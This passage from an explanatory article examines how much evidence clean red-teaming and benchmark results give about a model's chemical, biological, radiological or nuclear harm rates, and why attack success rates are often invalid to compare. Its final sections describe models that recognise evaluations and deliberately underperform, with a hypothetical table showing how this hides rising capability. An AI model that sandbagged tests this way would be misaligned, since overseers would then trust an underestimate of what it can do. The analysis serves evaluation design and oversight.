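clean trials. At a harm rate of 1 percent compared with half that, 138 prompts halve the odds of the higher rate and 458 cut them tenfold. At 1 in 1,000, the requirements are about 1,400 and 4,600. If 100,000 prompts are the most a developer can afford, a clean result can't halve the odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm is that rare, because nobody has reliable figures.

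The same formula applies to human trials. Thirty failed attempts give a ratio of 0.20 for a rate of 10 percent against 5, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. For 2 percent against 1, the ratio is 0.74, so the evidence is about as weak as that from the 520 prompts. When the higher rate is twice the lower, thirty failures at least halve the odds of the higher rate only if it is above about 4.5 percent.

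Whether one harmful output is stronger evidence than none depends on the rates being compared. With 520 prompts and the 1-in-1,000 rate, one harmful output gives a ratio of 1.54 and is stronger evidence than a clean result. At a rate of 1 percent, the clean result is stronger, because an evaluator would expect about five harmful outputs. However, these ratios only compare one rate with another. If the question is whether the model can produce the harm at all, one reproducible success can settle it, while failures alone barely help when success is rare.

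The formula assumes that trials are roughly independent. Ten rewordings of 52 requests are not 520 independent trials, so the real evidence could be much weaker than 0.77. The harm rate also depends on the scoring rule, since a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will record more harm from the same model. A clean automated result is evidence about the automated rate, but the formula does not estimate how far that rate is from what people achieve.

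Kaur extends the calculation to human and adaptive red-teaming by replacing the two harm rates with the attack's chances of success against a dangerous model and a safe one. If these are 90 and 10 percent, one failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. If both are 90 percent, a failed attack provides no evidence.

A developer can therefore learn more from a small human trial by making testers more likely to succeed if the model is dangerous. Suppose skilled testers would succeed half the time with a dangerous model and 5 percent of the time with a safe one. Five failures in a row would then be only 0.04 times as likely with the dangerous model as with the safe one. This is far stronger evidence than 30 novice failures provide for distinguishing a 2 percent success rate from a 1 percent rate. But the trial would measure the success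 rate of skilled testers, so a developer who needs the novice rate would have to estimate the difference.

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Developers often use it to compare models, and it is an obvious candidate for the proxy rate in a beta-binomial estimate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many such comparisons have no sound basis. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The underlying quantities must be comparable, and each reported rate must accurately measure its own quantity.

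They liken the problem to a medical study that compares the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year rate under an old one. A larger sample would not make that comparison fair. Red-teaming researchers make the same kind of mistake when they compare attacks that get one try with attacks that get many tries and count as successful if any one works.

A proxy's success rate can depend heavily on the number of tries allowed. If each try has an independent 2 percent chance of success, 50 tries have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A developer who mistook the 64 percent for a single-attempt rate, and gave it the weight of 60 human attempts, would turn 30 human failures into an estimated success rate of 42 percent. The beta-binomial estimate has no safeguard against such a proxy, which the plug-in rule would have ignored.

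Converting between the two kinds of rate is harder than this calculation suggests, because tries at the same prompt are rarely independent. If 2 percent of prompts always work and the rest never do, 50 tries at a prompt succeed no more often than one. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The average single-try success rate hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. Two sets of runs with the same average can therefore give very different results when attackers can try repeatedly.

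The choice of prompts raises a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify what counts as success and the attacker's possible harmful goals, resources, and information. A benchmark whose prompts come from a different mix of goals measures a different rate, even with a perfect judge.

For these reasons, a bias that a developer measured with one set of prompts, tries and scoring rules may not apply to another. Kaur similarly stresses that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone. Before reusing an old correction, a developer should at least check that the new automated runs follow the same procedure.

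### Models that recognise tests

The bias may change even when the procedure is identical, because the model can change how it responds to being tested. Kaur, like SecureBio, notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and treats this as a practical concern when interpreting clean results.

Suppose a model recognises a share s of the automated runs as tests and deliberately fails them. If it would otherwise succeed at a rate q, its success rate in the automated runs is (1 − s)q. The table gives a hypothetical example with two models, neither of which deliberately fails when people use it.

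| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated rate without holding back | 10% | 20% |
| Share of runs recognised as tests | 10% | 70% |
| Observed automated rate | 9% | 6% |
| Human rate | 8% | 16% |
| Proxy bias | +1 point | −10 points |

The human success rate doubles while the automated rate falls by a third. A developer who subtracts the older model's bias from the newer model's score would predict a human rate of 5 percent, less than a third of the true figure, and could not detect the mistake from the automated results alone.

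More runs don't solve the problem if the model reacts to something they all share, such as the format of the test. Kaur points out that the model's decision to behave differently then limits the total evidence from all the runs. For example, if a dangerous model has a 50 percent chance of recognising the whole evaluation and failing every task, a clean result can at best halve the odds that the model is dangerous, whether the evaluation uses 520 prompts or a million.

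A developer can allow for such changes by treating an old bias correction as uncertain. Suppose a human trial has no successes in 30 attempts, the corrected proxy is 0.02, and the bias could typically have changed by 10 percentage points since the last human trial. If the variance of the human estimate is calculated using a success rate of 0.02, the best weight on the proxy is only about 6 percent, so all 2,000 automated runs together count as much as two human attempts.

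The developer could check whether the model is holding back during tests by running the same tasks in two forms, one that resembles a standard evaluation and one that resembles ordinary use. A lower success rate in the evaluation-like form would suggest that it is. Finding no difference would not rule this out, because the model might have recognised both forms as tests.

The same could happen in the human trial. Dozens of accounts asking about the same unusual task within a few weeks, with safeguards turned off, may not look like ordinary use. If the model holds back there as well, the human and automated rates will both be too low and may agree closely, which would make the measured bias small. Combining the two sources would then make the developer more confident in an underestimate of what the model could do outside the trial.
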